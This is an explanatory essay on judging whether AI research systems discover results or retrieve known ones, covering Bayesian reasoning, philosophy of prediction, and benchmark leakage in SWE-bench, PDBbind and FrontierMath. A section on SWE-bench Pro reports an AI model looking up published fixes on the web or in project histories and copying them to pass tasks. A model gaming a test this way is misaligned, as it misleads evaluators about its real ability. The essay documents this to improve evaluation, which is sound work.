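# Judging AI scientific claims when validation relies on already known results

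## What separates discovering a result from finding or repeating a known one?

An AI research system is an AI model, or a set of models with tools, that proposes, tests or proves scientific claims. Some of these systems only search papers, run code and draft reports, while others also control laboratory robots. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts them by how much of the scientific process they cover. An assistant does one job, such as a literature search, under close human direction. An agentic system plans and carries out a computational project of many steps, and a self-driving laboratory uses the results of each physical experiment to choose the next. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses and revises them after experiments, such as Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Ding, Nannapaneni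 and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, define their own term, "autonomous research agent", more broadly, as any system driven by a language model that chooses its next action within at least one stage of research.

To give scientists evidence that an AI system's claims are sound, developers often set it a problem that humans have already solved and check whether it reaches the same answer. A match may mean that the system worked the answer out, in which case it may be able to do the same for an open problem. But the system may instead have found the answer somewhere, which is a useful but different skill.

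### Where a model's answer comes from

Most current AI research systems run on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, and some of the text ends up stored in them. A model can therefore answer a scientific question from its weights alone. If it has a search tool, it can find the answer in a paper. It can also derive the answer by working from data and general principles to a conclusion it has no copy of.

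Recall and derivation differ by degree inside a language model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave an open model, OLMo-2, the first 64 tokens (word fragments) of passages from its training data to see whether it would continue them word for word. They then removed the components of its weights that, when changed, had the least effect on its average error over a large sample of text. The model lost much of its ability to recite the passages. It also got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, while its logical reasoning and ability to answer from a supplied text held up. The researchers place these abilities on a continuum from verbatim recitation to reasoning from scratch. Recalling facts falls in between, because a model has to have stored "Paris is the capital of France" but can state it in wording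 that wasn't in its training data, so new wording in a scientific answer is not evidence that the model derived it.

Visible reasoning is also weaker evidence of derivation than it looks, because a model can write out a long chain of steps before an answer it simply remembered. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions, most of which needed no intermediate steps, and found that switching reasoning on still produced more correct answers. They also replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this replacement, accuracy on a single try was 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%. The extra computation helped the model recall answers even when the text contained no useful content. Writing down related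 facts improved accuracy further by helping the model recall the fact it needed.

### One drug, three histories

Retrieval means producing a result by finding it in a source or recalling it from training. Rediscovery means reaching a result that someone had already reached, without having access to it. Discovery means reaching a correct result that nobody had reached before.

In an invented example, a hospital team published a paper in 2024 showing that veltrosin, an old blood-pressure drug, also slows a disease that scars the lungs. In 2026 a researcher asks an AI research system for a treatment for this disease, and it answers "veltrosin". The answer is retrieval if the system gave it because the 2024 paper was in its training text, or because it ran a search and read the paper.

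Suppose instead that the system learned only from text written before 2024 and has no access to the web. The researcher gives it measurements of gene activity in scarred lungs. The system finds that the disease depends on a certain enzyme, connects this with the old observation that veltrosin blocks that enzyme, and proposes the drug. This is rediscovery, as long as the finding had not reached the system some other way.

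If nobody had tried veltrosin on lung patients before the system went through the same steps in 2026, and a clinical trial in 2028 showed that the drug works, the system would have made a discovery. But nobody could have known that until 2028.

The system outputs the same word in every version, so an evaluator who sees only the output cannot tell the versions apart. The evaluator has to find out what the system had access to and what humans had already published. The system does the same work in the rediscovery as in the discovery, and the difference is whether a hospital team had already found the result.

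The philosopher Margaret Boden draws the same distinction for people in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote it first, but the idea is still the girl's own. Boden's one exception is that an adult who had steered the conversation and introduced one or more of the key ideas would have a reason to withhold the credit. Similarly, in the veltrosin case, if the researcher who prepared the gene measurements kept only the genes that the drug affects, the system had much less left to work out.

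King uses "rediscovery" more loosely, for any reproduction of a known law, molecule or hypothesis, even if the answer was in the training data. Many developers do the same in their announcements, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a system had access to the answer.

### Tests with known and unknown answers

To score a system, an evaluator needs a ground truth, which is an independently established answer. In the first two histories, the hospital team's finding about veltrosin is the ground truth. A test is retrospective if its answers were already public when the system took it. In a prospective blind test, such as the long-running protein structure prediction contest CASP, the system submits its answers before the correct ones are public.

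Leakage is any route by which the answer to a test reaches the system being tested, and contamination is leakage through the training data. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) separates a "retrieval channel" from a "weights channel". An evaluator can close the retrieval channel by fixing which documents the system may read. The weights channel is harder to close because the evaluator usually receives a finished model, and the paper's protocol treats it as a threat to declare and audit.

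A model's training cutoff, the date after which no text or data entered its training, is often available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for instance, lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026 for that model. A finding that first appeared in March 2026 should be absent from the model's weights, though a search tool could still fetch it. Evaluators use such dates to make a temporal split, with training material from before a certain date and test results from after it.

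King mainly distinguishes retrospective reconstruction from prospective discovery. In King's view, reconstructing a known result can help show that a system is competent but does not establish creativity, because the target may have been in the training data or the literature, or the design of the test may have given it away. King rates a temporal split as stronger, though hints of the later result may already have been circulating. The strongest evidence comes from a problem that is still unsolved. The evaluators fix and record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knows the result, and then an independent experiment, observation or formal proof decides whether the answer is correct. This is stricter than a blind test because a correct answer is new, as well as not copied from a published source. In a blind test, somebody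 may already hold the answer without having released it.

Some retrospective benchmarks acknowledge that recovering a known result differs from discovering a new one. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives systems a frozen dataset and hides the conclusions that the original researchers drew from it. It does not present a high score as a first discovery, and it claims only "protocol-level blindness" because it cannot prove that a model never saw the papers during training. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which requires systems to recover published findings by running their own experiments in code, relies partly on the work involved. It notes that even a system whose model has seen the original paper must still write correct code and draw conclusions from its output. This requirement guards against simple recitation, but it is less effective against a system that remembers the conclusion and picks an analysis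 that leads to it.

Developers keep using known results mainly because they are easy to check. A program can compare a thousand answers with a thousand published ones in minutes. A new claim needs fresh evidence, and scientific experiments, as King notes, can take "hours, weeks or years", use up scarce materials and still give an ambiguous result. Failures are also easier to score on old problems. If a system proposes no treatment for a disease with no known treatment, nobody can say whether it missed one. New results are easier to check in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof without comparing it with an earlier answer. The check shows that the theorem is true, but not whether somebody had already proved it.

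### Correct, new, and the system's own

Announcements of AI results often conflate correctness, novelty and autonomy. King lists these as separate criteria and asks for different evidence on each. The evidence for novelty includes a prior-art search, which looks for earlier statements of the same result.

| Question | Evidence that King asks for | How the veltrosin claim could fail on this question alone |
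|---|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? | Independent experiment, observation or proof | The system reasoned its way to an untried idea, but patients on the drug do no better |
| Is it new? | A comprehensive prior-art search and a record from before the result came in | The drug works and the system worked this out unaided, but a hospital team had published it |
| Did the system produce it itself? | A complete log of human interventions and of sources | The drug works and nobody had published it, but a researcher named the decisive enzyme in the instructions |

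Developers do not give these questions equal attention. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had any reported method of checking whether their results were new.

A correct mathematical proof may not be new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a test in which language models solved several problems by carrying over a published proof, sometimes reusing its notation line by line, without citing it. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes a subtler case from the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. In a manuscript on the equations for fast charged particles moving in their own electromagnetic field, a key quantity is closely related to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The published summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the manuscript never mentions it, so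 someone who read only the manuscript would give the system too much credit. Xie's comparisons began as AI readings of the manuscripts, and Xie calls the verdicts on novelty provisional.

A result can also pass all three questions. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For infinitely many *n*, it constructed sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. This is more than the conjecture allowed. Outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, checked the proof and simplified it. King says the model worked autonomously. Novelty was easy to judge here because, unlike most results, this one settled a problem that specialists had worked on for decades, and they would have noticed an earlier solution.

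Some philosophers doubt that an AI system can ever pass the third question. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, describe a view they call Cognitivist, which holds that a discoverer must exercise competence in the field or have some awareness of the limits of that competence. This explains why the farmers who struck the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 are not credited with a scientific discovery. Duede and Friedman respond with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who as a second-year doctoral student noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" on a radio telescope's chart. She could not explain it at the time, yet she plainly discovered the pulsar. They propose that a discoverer is whoever reveals or closes a gap in knowledge, which an AI system can do.

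An evaluator can check where a system's answer came from without settling this dispute. A copied answer earns no credit on either view because it shows no competence in the field and closes no gap.

### When the parts are old and the whole is new

Real cases are less clear-cut than the definitions, because much good science joins facts that are already in print. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical articles dealt with the effects of dietary fish oil and another with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers go into spasm, and that no publication connected the two. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, which nobody had proposed. Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), in which 32 patients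 took either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson presented the trial as confirmation in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). An AI system that did the same as Swanson today would retrieve every premise from published work but reach the conclusion itself.

Most combinations are much less valuable than that. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that it is not very hard to chain a few well-known facts into a new one, but it is hard to find a result that matters. The commentary also doubted that an undisputed AI discovery would come soon, though events in mathematics have since made that doubt outdated. King's test is whether the system made a non-trivial causal contribution that changed what people could predict, explain or do. The test depends mostly on the word "non-trivial", which two competent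 specialists could apply differently to the same result.

Grading how new a result is works better than a yes-or-no verdict. Xie sorts mathematical devices into new, new combination, incremental and unclear, but still has to label some "combination leaning new". Boden also prefers to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways. Suppose one paper reported that veltrosin blocks the enzyme, another reported that the enzyme drives the scarring, and a system put the two together. Readers would learn more from a list of which links were already published and which the system supplied than from a ruling on whether the result is a discovery.

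## How much does reproducing a known result show?

Reproducing a known result is evidence of discovery ability only to the extent that a system without that ability would probably have failed. If the result is published, a system that can't make discoveries could often have retrieved it, so reproducing it shows little about discovery ability.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 AI research systems. Of these, 100 are discoverers, which can work out new results, and 900 are retrievers, which can only find or recall existing ones. The evaluator cannot tell them apart and asks them all to reproduce a published result. Each discoverer has a 50% chance of succeeding and each retriever has a 45% chance, so about 50 discoverers and 405 retrievers succeed. A system picked at random from the successful ones has about an 11% chance of being a discoverer, compared with 10% before the test.

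If the evaluator instead chooses a known but unreleased result, the discoverers still succeed with probability 0.5. The retrievers have no released answer to find, so they succeed with probability 0.02, through a lucky guess or a leak. About 50 discoverers and 18 retrievers succeed, so the chance that a successful system is a discoverer rises to 50/68, or about 74%.

Both calculations apply Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. In its odds form, the rule is:

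posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses, so a 10% chance that the system is a discoverer is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the system is a discoverer, divided by its probability if the system is a retriever. In the table, the discoverer's chance of success is always 0.5, and all the numbers are illustrative.

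| Result to reproduce | Retriever's chance of success | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance that a successful system is a discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.45 | 1.11 | 1.11 to 9 | 11% |
| Unpublished, but partly leaked | 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 9 | 22% |
| Unpublished | 0.02 | 25 | 25 to 9 | 74% |

At these rates, a model would have to reproduce 31 published results without a failure to provide as much evidence as it would by getting one unpublished result right. Even 31 would not be enough if the successes aren't independent, and a model that had one well-known paper in its training data probably had many of the others too.

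Nobody can look up these probabilities for a real system. Disputes about a rediscovery are mostly about the retriever's chance of success, which depends on how widely the answer had spread and how easy it was to guess.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long argued about a similar question for scientific theories: whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating one that somebody had already verified when the theory was constructed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later argued that timing alone is irrelevant, and that predictions look stronger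 because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. If the hypothesis was merely a guess, Keynes thought, coming first "adds nothing whatever to its value".

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends the value of prediction with a thought experiment about a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, reports the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. People Maher asked gave the first person about an even chance of being right about the last toss, but were nearly certain that the second would be right.

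The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Someone guessing would forecast 99 tosses correctly about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts, so a correct forecast should make even a person who thinks reliable coin forecasting extremely unlikely start to believe in it. But any onlooker can read back 99 results without a reliable method, so doing it is no evidence of one. The same applies to an AI system that has the answers in its training data.

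Maher also cites Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 described three undiscovered elements that would fill gaps in the periodic table. According to Maher, chemists were sceptical until they found two of them, and then expected the third, although the evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64. Scerri and Worrall dispute this account in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (2001). They point out that Mendeleev had already predicted unknown elements in 1869, and they find no sudden change of attitude when the discoveries came. They argue that fitting argon into the table mattered at least as much as any of the predictions.

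Marc Lange objected to the coin example. If the 99 tosses had alternated strictly between tails and heads, the onlooker's claim about the hundredth would be about as credible as the forecaster's. Lange concludes that credibility depends on whether something connects the results. This is a good objection if the question is whether the next claim is true, but an evaluator of AI systems usually also wants to know how the claimant reached it. Deborah Mayo's example of exam scores shows that these are different questions. A teacher who computes a class's average from the list of scores has built the claim entirely from the evidence, and the claim is still certain to be right. Similarly, an answer that a system copied from a sound paper may be well supported without showing that the system could have worked it out.

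### Evidence that nobody used

Taken strictly, Bayes' rule seems to make old evidence worthless. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that physicists already knew in 1915 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the shift, and other physicists found the argument very powerful. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after evidence e as

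P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

If everyone is already certain of a result e, then P(e) and P(e | T) are both 1, and by Bayes' theorem e doesn't change the probability of a theory T. This would mean that old evidence could never confirm a new theory, which Glymour called absurd.

One reply is to ask how much the evidence e would raise the probability of the theory T for someone who did not yet know e. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger, 2015) attributes this reply to Colin Howson. Glymour had doubted that there is an earlier degree of belief to start from. Astronomers became convinced of Mercury's anomaly gradually, through calculations by Urbain Le Verrier in the mid-nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb around 1890 and Eric Doolittle in 1912, so it is unclear which earlier degree of belief to use. Another reply is that physicists learned something new in 1915, that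 general relativity implies the old observation. Glymour thought this reply was right in a sense, but he doubted that logical implication alone was the relation that mattered.

The problem is less serious when an evaluator judges a system. The evaluator knows the published result but not whether the system will reach it, so the system's answer is new evidence about the system. The problem returns if the system proposes a theory to explain old data and the evaluator asks whether the theory is true.

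Elie Zahar and John Worrall instead proposed judging old evidence by whether the theorist used it to build the theory. On Zahar's account, Mercury's orbit supported general relativity because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. Worrall illustrates the idea with the wave theory of light, which does not by itself fix the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes then give the wave theory no independent support, because the physicist used them to find the wavelength. A correct prediction of the one-slit pattern from the same wavelength does support the theory.

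On this view, the dates do not matter in themselves. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that Maher identifies no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* likewise treats a claim as a prediction if the person making it does not know the outcome, even if somebody else does. So a 2024 finding, like the one about veltrosin, could count in favour of a system built in 2026, provided nobody used the finding to build it.

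Some philosophers object that a theory's standing should not depend on what was in the theorist's mind. This objection has less force for AI systems, because the evaluator wants to know how the system reached its answer. But that is harder to establish for AI systems than for people, because nobody can easily trace which passages in a language model's training data shaped a given answer. Michael Gardner noticed a similar difficulty with people, who may unconsciously fit a theory to a result they already know. He therefore thought it safer to ask what a theorist knew than what the theorist used. Evaluators make the same choice when they test a model only on results from after its training cutoff.

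### BACON and the fish-oil test

Early discovery programs had no large body of text to recall, but their developers could still supply much of the answer. BACON, by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, searched for equations that fitted tables of numbers. King describes it as looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities.

One of the laws it recovered was Johannes Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. Two rules are enough. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, multiply them. With distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years, the search goes like this:

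| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two to get D³/P², which is constant.

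BACON had no copy of the law to retrieve. But its developers gave it the columns for distance and time, whereas Kepler had to pick out those quantities from everything that astronomers recorded about the planets. A program that could only fit equations to the right columns would have succeeded just as surely, so BACON's success is no evidence that it could choose the columns itself. In King's view, BACON was important because it showed that a computer could carry out part of scientific discovery as a series of explicit operations, not because of the rediscoveries themselves.

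Literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of Don Swanson's work on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, had a related problem. Swanson connected the two partly through blood viscosity, which fish oil lowers and which tends to be high in Raynaud patients. Later programs automated the search for such intermediate terms. For many years, their developers tested them by checking whether they could repeat Swanson's finding, often using only articles from before his 1986 paper.

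That restriction kept Swanson's paper from the program, but the developers had all read it. They chose which kinds of terms to keep and how to rank the candidates, and they could adjust these settings until fish oil came near the top. If they did, they used the finding to set the program's parameters, just as two-slit fringes can be used to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. A test with one target also gives little indication of how many of the other highly ranked links were worthless. The test is even weaker for a language model, because its training data probably includes articles that present Swanson's finding as the field's standard example.

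### What failures can show

A failed rediscovery is often more informative than a successful one. Leaks and helpfully chosen data usually raise scores, so a system that does badly despite them probably lacks the ability being tested. Suppose an evaluator gives a system a 50% chance of being reliable at routine studies. Suppose also that a reliable system would reproduce a particular finding 95% of the time, and an unreliable one 45% of the time, partly through recall. A success would then raise the chance that the system is reliable to 68%, whereas a failure would lower it to 8%.

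A known result also comes with a record of how researchers reached it, so an evaluator can look for the step where a system went wrong. *FIRE-Bench* uses known results in both ways. Each of its 30 core tasks comes from a paper about how language models behave, most of them from leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Its developers chose papers with public data and models, specific findings, and experiments that can run within 24 hours on modest hardware.

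For each paper, a language model made a tree of research questions, from the broadest down to individual experiments. The developers picked an experiment behind a main figure or table and gave the AI agent the broader question just above it in the tree, along with the datasets and the measure to use. They withheld the original design and conclusion. One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. In the published result, accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or the end and lowest when it is in the middle.

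After the agent ran its experiment and stated its conclusions, another language model split the agent's conclusions and the published findings into single claims and matched them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100 and is high only if both are high.

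The developers ran each agent three times on each task, mostly in August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 46.7, Codex with GPT-5 41.9, OpenHands with GPT-5 37.9, and OpenHands with the smaller o4-mini 31.9. Results varied widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which means two perfect scores and a zero. On ten further tasks from computer vision and neural network analysis, Codex averaged 30.2, OpenHands with o4-mini 23.4, and OpenHands with GPT-5 13.3. The developers did not run Claude Code on these tasks, to save money.

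A language model traced each wrong or missing claim to a stage of the work, and the developers reviewed the results. Most errors came from planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer from writing or running code. In the task about long inputs, one agent ran a suitable experiment and found that accuracy fell after the start, but missed the slight recovery at the end. A single overall score would not have distinguished this mistake from a badly designed experiment.

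A task on racial bias shows both the value of this analysis and a weakness in it. The original researchers removed every sign of race from clinical notes, added back a single label, and compared GPT-3.5's predictions of hospital costs and length of stay. According to the developers, all the agents skipped the removal step, and two scored zero on every run. But in a run printed in the appendix, the agent did remove the cues. It found no significant difference between racial groups, though only 182 of the 500 model responses were usable. That conclusion counts as an error because it contradicts the paper, whether or not the paper is right.

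The developers checked whether agents were losing marks for valid new findings. Depending on the agent, 76% to 95% of the claims marked wrong contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question, and at most 11% were plausible alternatives. But the developers also treated the paper as correct in this check, so it could not identify cases where an agent was right and the paper was wrong.

Agents could also have remembered the papers or looked them up. The developers did not block web searches, but they inspected the logs and found no attempts to retrieve the originals. To look for signs that the models remembered the papers, they compared results on tasks from papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. They took the cutoffs to be 1 June 2024 for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5. They grouped tasks by difficulty so that having easier tasks among the older papers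 would not distort the comparison. The table gives average F1 scores for OpenHands, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
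| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If memory had helped a lot, scores should have been consistently higher before the cutoff. They were higher in three comparisons and lower in the other three. With the difficulty levels weighted equally, GPT-5 averaged 43 before the cutoff and 39 after it, and o4-mini averaged 35 and 34. GPT-5's 21-point drop on medium tasks is consistent with contamination, but it shrinks to 7 points when the ten further tasks are added. With so few tasks in each group, the comparison can rule out only a large and consistent effect of memory. The developers say only that it suggests there is no strong sign of contamination.

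## How do known answers leak into tests?

Known answers can leak to an AI system during training or testing. The system can also create a leak when it runs its own experiments.

### Test questions in the training text

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from real bugs in 12 public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. But the original repairs are public, and many developers train their models on code from the same projects.

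OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three leading models checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the bug report and the exact fix.

A model can pass a test by remembering details that skill alone could not supply. To pass one task from the web framework Django, a model had to add a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

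OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the bug fix. A model that has memorized the original fix passes such a test, even though other correct fixes fail. The examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

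OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer signs of memorization and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken.

### Near-copies in the training and test sets

The answer to a test item can leak through a training item that is almost the same. This has been a problem in drug design, where researchers train models to predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Most train their models on PDBbind, a database of about 19,400 protein-molecule pairs with measured binding strengths, and test them on a smaller collection called CASF.

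In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every protein-molecule pair in CASF with every pair in PDBbind. They measured how similar the proteins and the molecules were, and whether the molecules sat in the same position in the protein. They found nearly 600 close matches, involving 49% of the CASF pairs. The matched pairs also had similar binding strengths.

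One test of how far copying could go used a program that predicts binding strength by averaging the values for the five most similar protein-molecule pairs in the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, which is competitive with some published neural networks. A version that compared only the molecules and ignored the proteins reached 0.707.

The researchers then removed the training pairs that resembled test pairs, along with many near-duplicates within the training data, and retrained several models. The table gives typical errors on the 285 pairs in the 2016 version of CASF. An error of 1 means the predicted binding strength is wrong by a factor of ten.

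| Method | Error with the original training data | Error with the cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar pairs | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own model | 1.223 | 1.308 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30. Another published model, GenScore, lost much less accuracy, with a final error of 1.362. Leakage had therefore inflated some models' scores far more than others', so the original ranking was unreliable too.

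Having less training data is probably not the main reason for the drop. After removing the training pairs that resembled test pairs, Graber and colleagues also removed near-duplicates within the training data, and GEMS then did better on the test despite having fewer pairs to learn from. GEMS itself did much worse on the cleaned data at first, and recovered after they redesigned it. If they used CASF scores to choose between designs, some information about the test set reached the model. They also report competitive results on a separate benchmark.

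Overlap between training and test data is sometimes acceptable. A company that wants new molecules for a well-studied protein will have similar examples to train on, so a test with similar examples is realistic. But the inflated score misleads people who want predictions for unfamiliar proteins, a need that *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) describes as increasingly common in drug discovery. Splitting a database at random does not help, as *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) warned, because near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. For temporal splits, it also matters how accuracy falls as test items become less like the training data.

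### Answers within reach during the test

A system that has not memorised an answer may still find it while taking the test. Programmers store a project's history as commits, each recording a change to the code. Some SWE-bench test environments included commits from after the bug report, so an agent could search them for the fix and copy it.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the AI code editor company Cursor, used an AI agent to read the logs of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the attempts, and found it in the project's history in 9%. It had retrieved the answer in 63% of its successful attempts.

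Cursor then deleted the project histories and blocked internet access, except for software package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

About 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points came from repairs it had looked up, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks another way, so copying an answer does not prove that a system was unable to derive it. However, these figures don't measure ability cleanly, because some of the remaining successes may have come from memory and some of the loss from blocking ordinary online documentation.

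Leakage can also exaggerate progress. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with normal access, but only 6.0 points higher with restricted access. Opus 4.6 had gained almost nothing from normal access. The effect was smaller for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting lost 3.4 points when access was restricted.

A small clue can be enough to make an agent search for a known answer. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The test machine had a version of jq released after the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and looked for the fix.

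SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from its environments, and Cursor had been using older copies. An AI research system that can search the web can likewise look up the answer when an evaluator gives it a scientific question whose answer has been published. *FIRE-Bench* found no attempts to retrieve the original papers in its agents' logs, but most of those runs date from August 2025. Jain found much more of this behaviour in newer models, so evaluators cannot assume that the *FIRE-Bench* result still holds.

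### Developers with access to the answers

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that contributors had not known who was paying.

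In January 2025 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, but the agreement did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

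None of this shows that o3 had trained on the problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders had no way to check. A developer can also benefit from the solutions without training on them, for example by scoring several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that does best.

The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow a partial check, because a model that had learned the other answers should do worse on these 50. With so few problems, the check can detect only a large effect. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems and the two sets are equally hard, chance will produce a gap of 13 percentage points or more about one time in twenty.

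### Leakage in published research

AI research systems increasingly design and run machine-learning experiments themselves, and they can make the same mistakes as human researchers. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in published work and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In law, one review found such errors in 156 of 171 papers. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they suspect the total is a vast underestimate, because in many fields systematic searches find leakage in most of the papers sampled.

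They group the errors into three main types. Researchers may fail to keep the training and test data apart. They may give the model a variable that reveals the outcome, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. Or they may test on data that differs from the cases their claim is about, such as patients who are also in the training data when the claim is about new patients.

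To see how much such errors matter, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had released their code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older method that gives each variable a single weight. Only those four contained leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three and shrank to almost nothing in the fourth.

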